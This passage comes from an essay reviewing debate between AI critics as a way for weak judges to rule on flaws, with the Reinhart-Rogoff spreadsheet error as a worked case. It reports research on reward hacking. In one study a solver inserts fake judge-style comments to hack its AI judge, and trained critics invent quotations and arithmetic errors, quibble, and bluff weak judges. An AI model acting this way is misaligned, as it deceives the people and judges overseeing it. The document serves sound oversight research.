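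When critics debate a program, a failed check can help the defending critic. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) describes a program that moves items from one list to another and must keep the total number constant. Its author had placed the check after an item is removed from one list but before it is added to the other, when the total is briefly one short. The error message shows only that the check failed, which a prosecuting critic could present as evidence that the program loses items. A step-by-step trace shows that the check is in the wrong place.

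In data analysis, a critic can sometimes work out the largest effect an error could have without correcting it. Suppose an analyst claims that most of a survey's 1,000 respondents support a policy, but forgot to count 20 replies. Of the 980 counted, 588 were in favour. Even if all 20 missing replies were against, support would be 58.8%, so the judge can confirm the claim without seeing those replies.

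When the flaw is in a plan, the judge may only need to check simple addition. Suppose a team plans to open a clinic in 30 days but has forgotten a 10-day inspection. If the inspection can take place during staff training, the defending critic can show a revised calendar with the same opening date. But if it must follow 18 days of building work and precede a 5-day licence check, the prosecuting critic can show that the three steps take 33 days. Reordering the steps would not help, although faster building work might. However, the durations are forecasts, and nobody can test them by repeating the project.

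### The spreadsheet error in *Growth in a Time of Debt*

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a short paper on public debt and economic growth. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, they grouped the years by each country's debt relative to its GDP. Average growth was 4.1% a year in the lowest-debt group, 2.8% in each of the two middle groups, and −0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper in support of reducing public debt.

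*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) reports that a formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's working spreadsheet stopped five rows too early, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted this error but rejected two other complaints, that they had selectively excluded some early postwar years and that they had weighted the data badly.

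A debate over the confirmed flaw would start from an agreed sentence such as "the formula left out five of the 20 countries". The prosecuting critic could open with the most striking result from Herndon and colleagues, that average growth at debt above 90% of GDP was really 2.2%. But reaching that figure also involved restoring excluded years, changing the weighting and fixing a small copying error. The defending critic would ask for a re-run that corrects only the formula. Reinhart and Rogoff published one in *Errata* (2013), and the average rose by 0.3 percentage points, to 0.3%.

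Herndon and colleagues also calculated the average with each combination of choices, so the judge can see whether the effect of the slip depends on the disputed ones. These are their figures for growth above 90% debt, in percent:

| Years included | What counts equally | Without the slip | With the slip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Each year of each country | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Some early years left out | Each year of each country | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
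| All | Each country | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Some early years left out | Each country | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The last row uses the 2010 paper's choices. Whichever choices the judge prefers, the slip lowered the average by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The re-runs settle that question in the defending critic's favor, because an increase from 0.0% to 0.3% still leaves growth far below that of the other groups.

The same figures show why the published average was so low. Without the slip, the paper's choices give an average of 0.3%. Restoring the missing years alone raises it to 1.9%, as does changing the weighting alone. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, attributed most of the difference to weighting, but a prosecuting critic could just as fairly attribute it to the missing years.

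The reason is that the paper left out four of New Zealand's five high-debt years, including three with growth above 7%. The remaining year was 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. Because the paper weighted each country equally, that single year counted as much as 19 years of British data. Either change greatly reduces that year's influence.

In their *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff added two of the missing years for New Zealand and tried two historical series for its growth. Keeping their own weighting, they got an average of 2.0% with one series and 1.0% with the other. The published figure was therefore wrong by at least one percentage point, but mostly for reasons other than the slip. A judge asked only about the slip should rule it harmless, even though the paper's most striking number was wrong.

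Whether the 2010 paper's main message survived the corrections depends on which claim counts as the main message. Its summary said that when debt was above 90% of GDP, median growth was about one percent lower and "average (mean) growth rates are several percent lower". *Errata* quotes only the part about the median as the central finding, while Herndon and colleagues quote both. After all the corrections, median growth above 90% was 2.5% or 1.9%, depending on the New Zealand series used, compared with 2.9% in the next lower debt group. The gap is 0.4 or 1.0 percentage points, so the claim about the median holds up better with the series that gives 1.9%.

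The day after receiving the critique, Reinhart and Rogoff denied in *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism* that the slip significantly affected their central message. They pointed out that their critics also found lower growth above 90% (2.2%) than in the group below (3.2%). Herndon and colleagues answered that growth does not fall sharply at 90%. Between 2000 and 2009, it was higher above 90% (1.7%) than in the group below (1.3%). The two sides were partly defending different claims, so both could be right.

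Some disputed points were easier to check. CEPR (2013), a think tank in Washington, called the remaining gap small and nowhere close to statistically significant. For 1950 to 2009, Herndon and colleagues later reported average growth of 2.1% when debt was above 90% of GDP and 3.1% in the next lower debt group, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.2. If every yearly figure were independent, that gap would be almost three times its standard error, which usually counts as significant. But a country's growth in one year is related to its growth in the next, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A judge who did this calculation would at least know not to accept "nowhere close" without further argument.

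Re-running the calculation could not settle how to weight the countries. Reinhart and Rogoff did not want Greece, with 19 high-debt years, to dominate the result. Herndon and colleagues objected to giving one bad year in New Zealand as much weight as 19 years in Britain. Econbrowser's *Reinhart-Rogoff data problems*, a blog post by the econometrician James Hamilton, explains that each method rests on an assumption. If all countries can expect the same growth at high debt, every year is equally informative and should count equally. If countries differ and the aim is to describe a typical one, averaging each country first makes sense. In that case, the best estimate lies between the two results, because a longer record gives a more precise average. Hamilton's follow-up, Econbrowser's *Reinhart-Rogoff and Herndon-Ash-Pollin*, finds no deep flaw in averaging each country first and no obvious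 advantage in counting every year equally.

But a re-run can show how much this disagreement matters. With all the missing years restored, changing the weighting moves the average only from 1.9% to 2.2%. The judge can see that the choice makes little difference without settling the statistical question.

None of these calculations shows whether high debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt. Supply Side Liberal's *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data* calls this a key remaining issue.

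### Rules for the exchange

The judge should choose the claim to be debated before the critics know their sides, so that neither can insist on the version that suits it. Work often comes with several claims of different strength. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) distinguishes the statement that a computer checked, the theorem in the manuscript and the broader achievement advertised to readers. The debt paper had a similar range, from an average in a table to the "conclusive" evidence claimed in a US budget plan.

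For the spreadsheet error, the judge might have written "average growth above 90% debt was at least one point lower than in the group below". With only that error corrected, the *Errata* averages are 0.3% and 2.5%, a gap of 2.2 points, so the claim still holds.

The judge should settle the limit on repairs at the same time. One possible rule comes from a prompt that Dang and colleagues use to compare two solutions. It treats a problem as minor if the solution's own definitions are enough to fix it, and as a weakness if the fix needs new ideas.

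**The judge can ask each critic what would defeat its case.** A critic assigned a side may not believe its own argument, but it can still say what evidence would refute it. In *A First Proof Sprint* (2026), an account of work on a set of research problems, the AI critic Codex called one proof the least recoverable of those it had attacked. It added that the authors might save the proof by replacing the weakest step with a precise known theorem for the objects in question, so they knew what to look for. In the debt case, the defending critic could have agreed to lose if correcting the slip alone brought the two groups within half a point of each other. A critic might try to protect itself by naming a condition that nobody could meet, so its opponent should be able to challenge the condition before the argument starts.

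**The judge should be able to question both critics.** The most useful question about the spreadsheet would have been "what is the average if you correct only this formula?" The prosecuting critic would have no reason to volunteer the answer. The judge could also ask each critic to repeat its calculation with the opponent's weighting.

The judge should also ask which words of the written claim a certificate supports or refutes. Of 21 ProofCouncil answers that researchers reviewed, two correctly solved an easier problem than the one set. Schmitt and colleagues note that the system's own critic is unlikely to catch such mistakes, because it reads the problem the same way as the answer's author. Two debating critics could also share a misreading, so the judge has to compare the certificate with the original wording.

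## When does the theory of debate favour the critic who is right?

Sometimes neither critic can produce a repair or a counterexample short enough for the judge to check. The judge then has to rely on the critics' arguments, and the critic who is right has an advantage only if the rules of the debate provide one. Theorists model this kind of debate as a game between two players, decided by a judge with limited time, and try to prove that the honest player wins under the rules.

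### Arguments with a mistake nobody can find

The 2018 proposal's hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute has its strongest support in an idealised version of debate, where both debaters have unlimited computing power. If a long argument is wrong, the honest debater knows which part is at fault and can narrow the dispute until what remains is small enough to check. A judge who can do only short calculations could then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The weakness in this result, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, is that the second debater must find the flawed part, which can take far more computation than writing the argument did.

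Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, described in an interview with 80,000 Hours how this weakness appeared in practice. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes fixed several faults in the rules but found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with a complicated, plausible argument that contained a mistake neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point to it.

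Barnes described the problem in 2020, and researchers now call such an argument obfuscated. Buhl and colleagues explain that, under the classic rules, a debater who cannot find a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, so a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw. Irving considers later experiments too underpowered to have detected the problem.

In a debate over a confirmed flaw, both critics know where the flaw is, but either can still make an obfuscated argument about whether it matters. Suppose a lemma in a 200-page proof is false. The defending critic might offer a 40-page replacement containing a subtle mistake that neither critic can find. Or the prosecuting critic might offer an equally long argument that no replacement could work. Either way, the judge sees an elaborate argument that the opponent can't answer.

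Irving also told 80,000 Hours that a model may be better at finding evidence for one side, even when the other side's evidence ought to win. If both critics are copies of a model that is good at tracing the consequences of an error but poor at finding repairs, the prosecuting critic will have an advantage whether or not the flaw is decisive. Assigning the sides at random would not remove this advantage.

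### Two attempts to avoid the problem

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which works for debaters with limited computing power, but only for a narrower class of problems. Li and colleagues consider applying it to an argument that splits repeatedly into smaller parts. The judge would have to answer only one question, but the computation would still grow with the number of parts at the lowest level. An argument that splits into 99 parts at each of three levels has 99³, or 970,299, parts at the lowest level.

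The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Bob can therefore express doubt without locating the mistake. Buhl and colleagues explain that this works only if the conclusion is stable, meaning small changes in those probabilities do not alter it.

To see why stability matters, suppose Bob knows that exactly one step of a 100-step proof is wrong, but not which one. He should give each step a 99% chance of being right, even though the proof is certainly wrong. Alice gives every step 100%. They differ by only one percentage point on each step, which is too little for a judge to test, but they reach opposite conclusions about the proof.

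Now suppose that a claim depends on a majority vote among published papers, and Alice says that two-thirds of them support it. Bob can be certain that the claim is false only if the supporting papers have, on average, at least a 25% chance of being bad. A judge is much more likely to settle a disagreement that large by looking at a few papers.

When a question lacks stability, prover-estimator debate returns no answer rather than a false one. But Buhl and colleagues concede that the method is not very useful if this happens often. Irving also requires that Alice know how to answer the sub-claims correctly. The guarantee is limited too. Training should make the debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions, but they may still be dishonest on any particular one. Bob has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy Alice might adopt, but that reply may depend on her strategy in complicated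 ways.

### A protocol that limits how fragile an argument can be

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that covers the same class of problems and gives a guarantee for each individual question. It works like this:

1. Alice says whether the claim is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Everyone has already agreed on a rule for combining those answers. If the rule does not give the answer that Alice gave for the whole claim, Alice loses.
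3. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit allows, Bob objects and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that sub-claim alone.
4. After d levels, the judge answers the last sub-claim directly. Alice wins if the judge's answer matches Alice's.

The measure of sensitivity in step 3 is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ (rho). A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if being wrong about all of them, and right about the rest, would change the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that achieves this, and it can be found with linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

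Bob then picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong must form a sensitive block. That block has a weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of its members with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The protocol avoids the problem that Barnes found because Bob only needs to understand how the sub-claims fit together, not which ones are wrong.

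Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that everyone will accept if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them qualify. A majority is 50, so the claim fails only if at least 17 of the 66 are bad. If Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, any 17 of them have a total weight of 1, and all 66 have a total weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. (Li and colleagues give 4, the value for exactly two-thirds of a very large number of papers.) If the claim is false and Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a bad paper. One bad paper doesn't make the claim fail, because 65 good ones are still a majority.

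If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify, one bad paper is decisive. Each of the 50 now needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50 and Bob's chance of picking the bad paper may be only 2%.

The table adds three cases. Li and colleagues do not work through these numbers, but they follow from the definition:

| What the claim rests on | ρ | Bob's minimum chance of catching a false claim in one round | One bad sub-claim is |
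|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 papers, 66 in support | 3.9 | 26% | Harmless |
| A majority of 99 papers, 50 in support | 50 | 2% | Decisive |
| A single premise | 1 | 100% | Decisive |
| Two premises, either of which is enough | 1 | 100% | Harmless |
| A proof with 100 indispensable steps | 100 | 1% | Decisive |

ρ measures how well a decisive set of errors can be hidden among the sub-claims, not how much a flaw matters. A claim with one premise and a claim with two alternative premises both have a ρ of 1, but a flaw in one premise ruins only the first claim. In a debate over a confirmed flaw, somebody has already found the error. To see whether it matters, the judge can mark that sub-claim as false and apply the combining rule again.

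However, ρ helps with flaws nobody has found yet. Suppose the critics confirm bad papers one at a time, starting with 66 papers in support. After one, ρ is 65/16, or about 4.1. After ten it is 8, and after sixteen it is 50. Each of the first sixteen bad papers is harmless, but the seventeenth is decisive. A judge who compared each new flaw with the original 66 would call all seventeen harmless, so the judge has to keep a running count of confirmed flaws.

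### What the guarantee costs

The chance of catching a false claim shrinks with every level of the debate. If ρ is 4 at each of three levels, Bob catches a lying Alice with a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. At that rate, 191 separate debates are enough to catch a false claim with 95% probability, far fewer than the 970,299 parts an exhaustive check would cover if each level had 99 sub-claims. In general, the chance over d levels is at least 1 in ρ^d, so the number of debates needed grows as ρ^d. If every level consisted of 100 indispensable steps, ρ³ would be a million, the same as the number of steps at the bottom, and the protocol would save nothing.

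Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better on the same argument if it can only access the judge by asking questions. If ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels and the questions at the bottom are all different, any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 58 answers from the judge. In some well-known results, computer scientists have got round such black-box limits by using the internal structure of a computation, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this with human judgement, since that would more or less mean reading the judge's code.

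Honesty is each player's best strategy, whatever the other does. If the claim is true, Alice wins every time, provided Alice can break it into sub-claims with a low enough ρ and answer them correctly. If the claim is false, Bob will almost certainly expose Alice over enough repeated debates just by following the prescribed method of picking sub-claims.

But Alice can also lose when she is right. With a limit of 10 on ρ, she would lose with a correct 100-step proof or a true claim that exactly 50 of 99 papers support. Such a loss means that her argument was too fragile to use, and the judge should not take the loss as evidence that her claim is false.

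Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and fails if one of those judgements is wrong. This is convincing for the social-science example, where a judge who misreads one paper in a hundred could easily reverse a 50–49 result, but less so for mathematics, where long chains of necessary steps are normal and a computer can often check each one. The restriction would also exclude many ordinary plans, because a project with 30 necessary tasks fails if any one task fails.

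### When the critics disagree about the combining rule

The theorems depend on the combining rule giving the right answer to the whole claim whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right. All parties must accept the rule before the debate starts, and Li and colleagues also require that people can easily verify that it works. If the critics in a debate over a confirmed flaw accept such a rule, they have little left to argue about except whether the other sub-claims are true, which the protocol can test. But critics who disagree about a flaw's significance often disagree about the rule itself, and in that case the theory gives no advantage to the critic who is right.

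The social-science example contains a disagreement of this kind. Li and colleagues first say that people would believe the claim if most of the correct papers supported it. They then define the rule as a majority vote over all the papers, in which a paper counts in favour if it is correct and supports the claim. The two versions can give different results.

Suppose that 51 of 99 papers support the claim and the other 48 are sound but do not. Two of the 51 then turn out to be invalid. Among the correct papers, 49 of 97 still support the claim, so the flaws are harmless. But in a vote over all 99 papers, only 49 of the 99 count in favour, so the flaws are decisive. This slip in an informal example does not affect the theorems, but it shows how two people could agree on every fact about every paper, think they had agreed on the rule, and still give opposite rulings.

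The disagreement over how to weight the figures in *Growth in a Time of Debt* when averaging them was more substantial. A debate protocol could have helped a judge check whether a particular figure was right, but it could not have determined which averaging method to use.

Proofs raise a different difficulty. The theorem that n³ − n is always divisible by 3 is true, but one step of the author's proof was false. A rule that accepts the theorem only if every step is true would reject it, so the rule is not valid for the claim "the theorem is true". It is valid for the claim "this proof is correct as written", but then every false step that the proof uses is decisive, whether or not it can be repaired.

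An honest Alice defending the theorem would avoid the difficulty by presenting the repaired proof from the start. That would establish the theorem, but it would not show the judge how much work the repair took. The protocol helps the judge decide whether a claim is true. In a debate over a confirmed flaw, the judge may also need to decide whether the flawed work can be saved with an acceptable amount of repair, which the protocol does not measure.

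One possible response is to make the rule itself a sub-claim. Alice would then have to defend both "most of the papers support this" and "a majority of papers is the right test". With 66 of 99 papers in support, this raises ρ only from about 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob would pick the new sub-claim about one time in five. But the debaters would still have to settle whether a majority is the right test, either by breaking that question down with another agreed rule or by putting it to the judge directly.

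This would work if the question about the rule were easier than the original dispute. For example, a judge may be able to tell whether step 9 of a proof uses step 5 by reading step 9. But if the critics disagree about whether one large trial should outweigh twenty small studies, the judge may have called for a debate because they don't know the answer to that question.

### Could a judge keep up?

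In the October protocol, the judge has to understand how the sub-claims combine and answer one small question at the end, but doesn't have to follow the rest of the argument. The judge's answers still have to be reliable. Buhl and colleagues list good human input as a separate assumption, which fails if judges make systematic errors.

Researchers disagree about how far people can control systems much more capable than themselves. In August 2026, at the alignment conference ILIAD III, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI could be catastrophic. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning superhuman AI is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

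Their disagreement is about a much larger task than ruling on one flaw. If Yudkowsky is right, better debate rules would not be enough to make superhuman AI safe, but a weak judge might still rule correctly on whether a missing case in a proof matters.

Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky but also considers existing methods inadequate. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that obfuscated arguments could defeat any method of scalable oversight, not only debate, and that nobody has a good solution. Irving also said that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns, while people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. That would be a problem even for a short debate under the October protocol, because a three-level debate has three consecutive rounds in which Alice breaks down a claim and Bob responds.

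## What have experiments with AI critics and weak judges found?

To test whether debate helps a weak judge, researchers choose questions with known answers, hide those answers from the judge, and compare how often it rules correctly with and without the debate. So far they have asked judges whether an answer is right, not how much an admitted flaw matters, so we can only infer from their results how well debate would work for a confirmed flaw.

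### When only the debaters can read the text

The first clear successes came from reading comprehension. In the set-up described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters had read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show certified quotations from it to the judge, who had not read it. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in this setting when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024 another group got good results with AI debaters too.

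In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to debate copies of itself, favouring the speeches that the judge found convincing. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Accuracy did not improve when they trained a lone consultant to persuade the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate sees the other's. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. So most of debate's benefit in that experiment came from the judge reading both sides, and less came from the advocates answering each other.

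When debaters can read a story that the judge can't, they may help mainly by finding the right passage. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Broader tests in 2024 covered mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge and the debaters saw the same material. In Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller in these tests. Carro and colleagues add that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

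A judge ruling on a confirmed flaw can read the whole work, as in the less encouraging tests. But in a 200-page proof, a critic who points to the one page that uses the broken lemma is also showing the judge a passage they would have missed. The results with hidden stories may therefore be more relevant to long works than to short ones.

### When the judge can read the solution

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues tested debate on competition programming problems and on the grid puzzles described earlier. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, and was weaker than the model that produced the solution.

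Their main score, macro-F1, is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. It penalises a judge who always gives the same verdict. If 61% of the solutions were correct, a judge who accepted all of them would be 61% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

The gains in this table are in hundredths of that score, compared with open consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did some of its own checking in the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed.

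| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

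The third gain fell to 7.3 when the judge had a simpler prompt, and the last two are too small to distinguish from zero. Where debate helped, the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and both failed for the last two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

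Elasky and colleagues describe two of the debates in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post about the same experiment. In one debate, a program had to build a tree (a branching network with a single root) with n points. Each point's branch consists of that point and everything below it, and the sizes of all the branches had to add up to s. The program treated a request as impossible only if s was less than n. The judge, working alone, tried the sample inputs and accepted the program.

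The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n points is 2n − 1. For three points this is 5, so no tree can have a total of 3, but the program would accept a request for one. The judge confirmed the calculation and rejected the program.

In the other debate, the program worked for n = 1 and above but printed a wrong answer for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks in which the code had a special rule for n = 0. The code had no such rule, but the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence.

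In both debates the critic supplied a failing input, which is a good certificate, but the second judge did not really test it. For programs, whoever runs the debate can easily fix this by executing the code and showing the judge the output. This fix isn't available when the judge has to check a repaired proof by reading it.

The June 2026 revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics problems. Debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task, but consultancy may be too easy to beat. On the mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.68 with consultancy, 0.75 with debate, and 0.75 when it saw only the solution. The consultant lowered the judge's score by persuading it to accept wrong solutions, while debate left the score unchanged.

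The revision also reports that the stronger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because critics make mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. The high rates of checking in the table don't rule this out, because they come only from correct verdicts.

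In these experiments the critic could agree with the solution, so a judge could do well by trusting a good critic. One commenter on the blog post objected that the setup was closer to assisted grading than to debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format is not adversarial. In a debate over a confirmed flaw the critics always disagree, so the judge can't simply accept what both say. It could still consistently favour one role, for example the prosecuting critic because it sounds more careful.

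### Do replies change the ruling?

Elasky and colleagues also ran debates without rebuttals, in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. For the three pairs that had gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The rebuttals had no measurable effect on the score.

This may be bad news for a debate over a confirmed flaw. In an ordinary debate, the critic opens by naming a flaw, and the solution's author replies that the flaw is not real or does not matter. When both critics agree from the start that the flaw is real, the debate skips this opening and consists entirely of what would ordinarily be rebuttal.

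But rebuttals could add little in these tasks. In the programming tasks, a failing input shows both that the flaw exists and that the program fails. In the puzzles, any wrong cell makes the answer wrong. So after a sound opening statement, the author usually had no honest defence left. A defending critic who had found a two-line repair would give the judge new information, but the experiment does not show whether that would change a ruling.

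The result suggests keeping the exchange short. Each critic could write one statement without seeing the other's, as in double consultancy, and whoever runs the debate could add replies only if tests showed they improved the rulings.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that the value of a rebuttal depends on the task. In 2026 it tested debate by approximating training instead of running it. A model wrote many solutions to each question, many critiques of each solution and many rebuttals, and a weaker judge scored the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each side increasingly used whatever worked best on the judge. They measured the accuracy of the winning solutions rather than that of the judge.

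On programming problems, solutions selected for the judge's approval became less accurate as the selection grew stricter, and adding a critic prevented this. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further for programs and puzzles but lowered it for proofs written in Lean. Choosing the most effective critiques made no significant difference, but a small effect would have been hard to detect with only 28 questions.

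The critics in that experiment had no private space to think. They often announced a flaw, realised that it was not one, and went through several more before finding a real problem. By then, the researchers say, the judge would be very suspicious even of a correct objection. Stipulating the flaw beforehand would prevent this, although a critic could still lose credibility by announcing repairs that do not work.

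### Training critics to win

Elasky and colleagues only prompted the models in their experiments and did not train them to win. Training a critic to win could make it better at explaining flaws, or it could encourage judge hacking, where the critic wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained one model to play both solver and critic on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) A smaller model, kept fixed during training, judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The team sampled eight verdicts from the judge for each exchange. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure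 progress.

When the solver trained without a critic, it quickly learned to hack the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began to insert comments written to look like they came from the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not fall after its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap, though that is only about two percentage points. The DeepMind team considers the stability more important. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't stop training at the right moment.

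The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to bluff this judge by making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. When the team let the solver reply, the judge stayed reliable for longer and focused more on the mathematics. The solver then became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Preliminary tests with the stronger judge had shown no benefit from a reply.

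This is the best available evidence that a weak judge needs to hear from both sides. It also helps explain why Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, since their critics had not been through training that rewards bluffing. But in its replies, the solver learned to write in bold and capitals and to accuse the critic of misconduct.

### How an honest critic became a quibbler

In its standard prompt, the DeepMind team told the critic to be an "Honest Broker". If the final answer was wrong, the critic should explain the single error that changed the outcome and leave out minor issues. If the answer was right, the critic should say so. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did.

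The trained critic mainly either pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped or failed to justify, or quibbled about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether a number was supposed to be real or complex. It behaved the same way when a different prompt asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

The reward calculation helps explain this. Quibbles seldom won a majority of the eight verdicts, but a critic received 0.125 for winning even one. A critic that admitted a correct solution was correct could expect almost no reward. A prosecuting critic trained in the same way would have the same incentive to exaggerate a harmless flaw, even if it were prompted to be fair. Rewarding critics only for winning a majority of verdicts might discourage quibbling, but the team did not report testing that.

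The stipulated sentence would stop the critic from inventing the flaw, but not from inventing its consequences. In one version of the experiment, the team told the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong conclusion. The critic made up arithmetic errors, the judge believed them, and training did not correct the behaviour. A prosecuting critic could similarly claim that a later theorem depends on a broken lemma when it does not. The judge should therefore ask for the page and line where the theorem uses the lemma.

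**Limits on length were also necessary.** In preliminary runs without them, the critic's responses grew much longer and won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this. The DeepMind team warns that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. But word limits also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

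Such a limit could be especially hard on a defending critic, since a repaired proof may take a page while "this step is false" takes four words. A compromise would be to limit each critic's argument but not its certificate. This would be safe only if the judge or a program could check the certificate. Otherwise, a long repair with a hidden mistake would be an obfuscated argument.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with those of a concurrent experiment on easier problems. The model there could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes approved the solution in the first and rejected it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. Critics debating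 whether a confirmed flaw matters cannot do this if they write their last statements simultaneously.

In both experiments, a critic rewarded only for condemning solutions learned to condemn correct ones. This harmed the judge more in one experiment than in the other, but the experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why. Neither included a critic assigned to argue that an admitted flaw is harmless.

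### Right answers from bad reasoning

The judge in the DeepMind experiment ruled on the solver's final answer rather than its reasoning. Flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer, so a judge that noticed a flaw could no longer rely on the solver's derivation and might have to solve the problem itself. The DeepMind team points out that this is much harder than recognising one mistaken step, and that it removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

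Elasky and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in pilot debates. Models often reached the correct answer to a mathematics problem through steps that made no sense. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, and the models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. The researchers concluded that a judge who is shown a flaw in the reasoning learns little about whether the answer is correct.

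If the work only has to give the right number, a bad step that still leads to it is harmless. But the judge needs some other reason to believe the number before ruling the step harmless. The defending critic has to supply that reason, for instance with a short new derivation or a way to check the answer by substitution.

A defending critic could be right about a flaw and still have trouble convincing the judge. The DeepMind team also trained a critic with two kinds of reward based on the correct answers. When the reward depended on the critic's own verdict, the critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well. When the reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict, the critic improved only slowly. The team does not know whether the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

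### Human judges and panels

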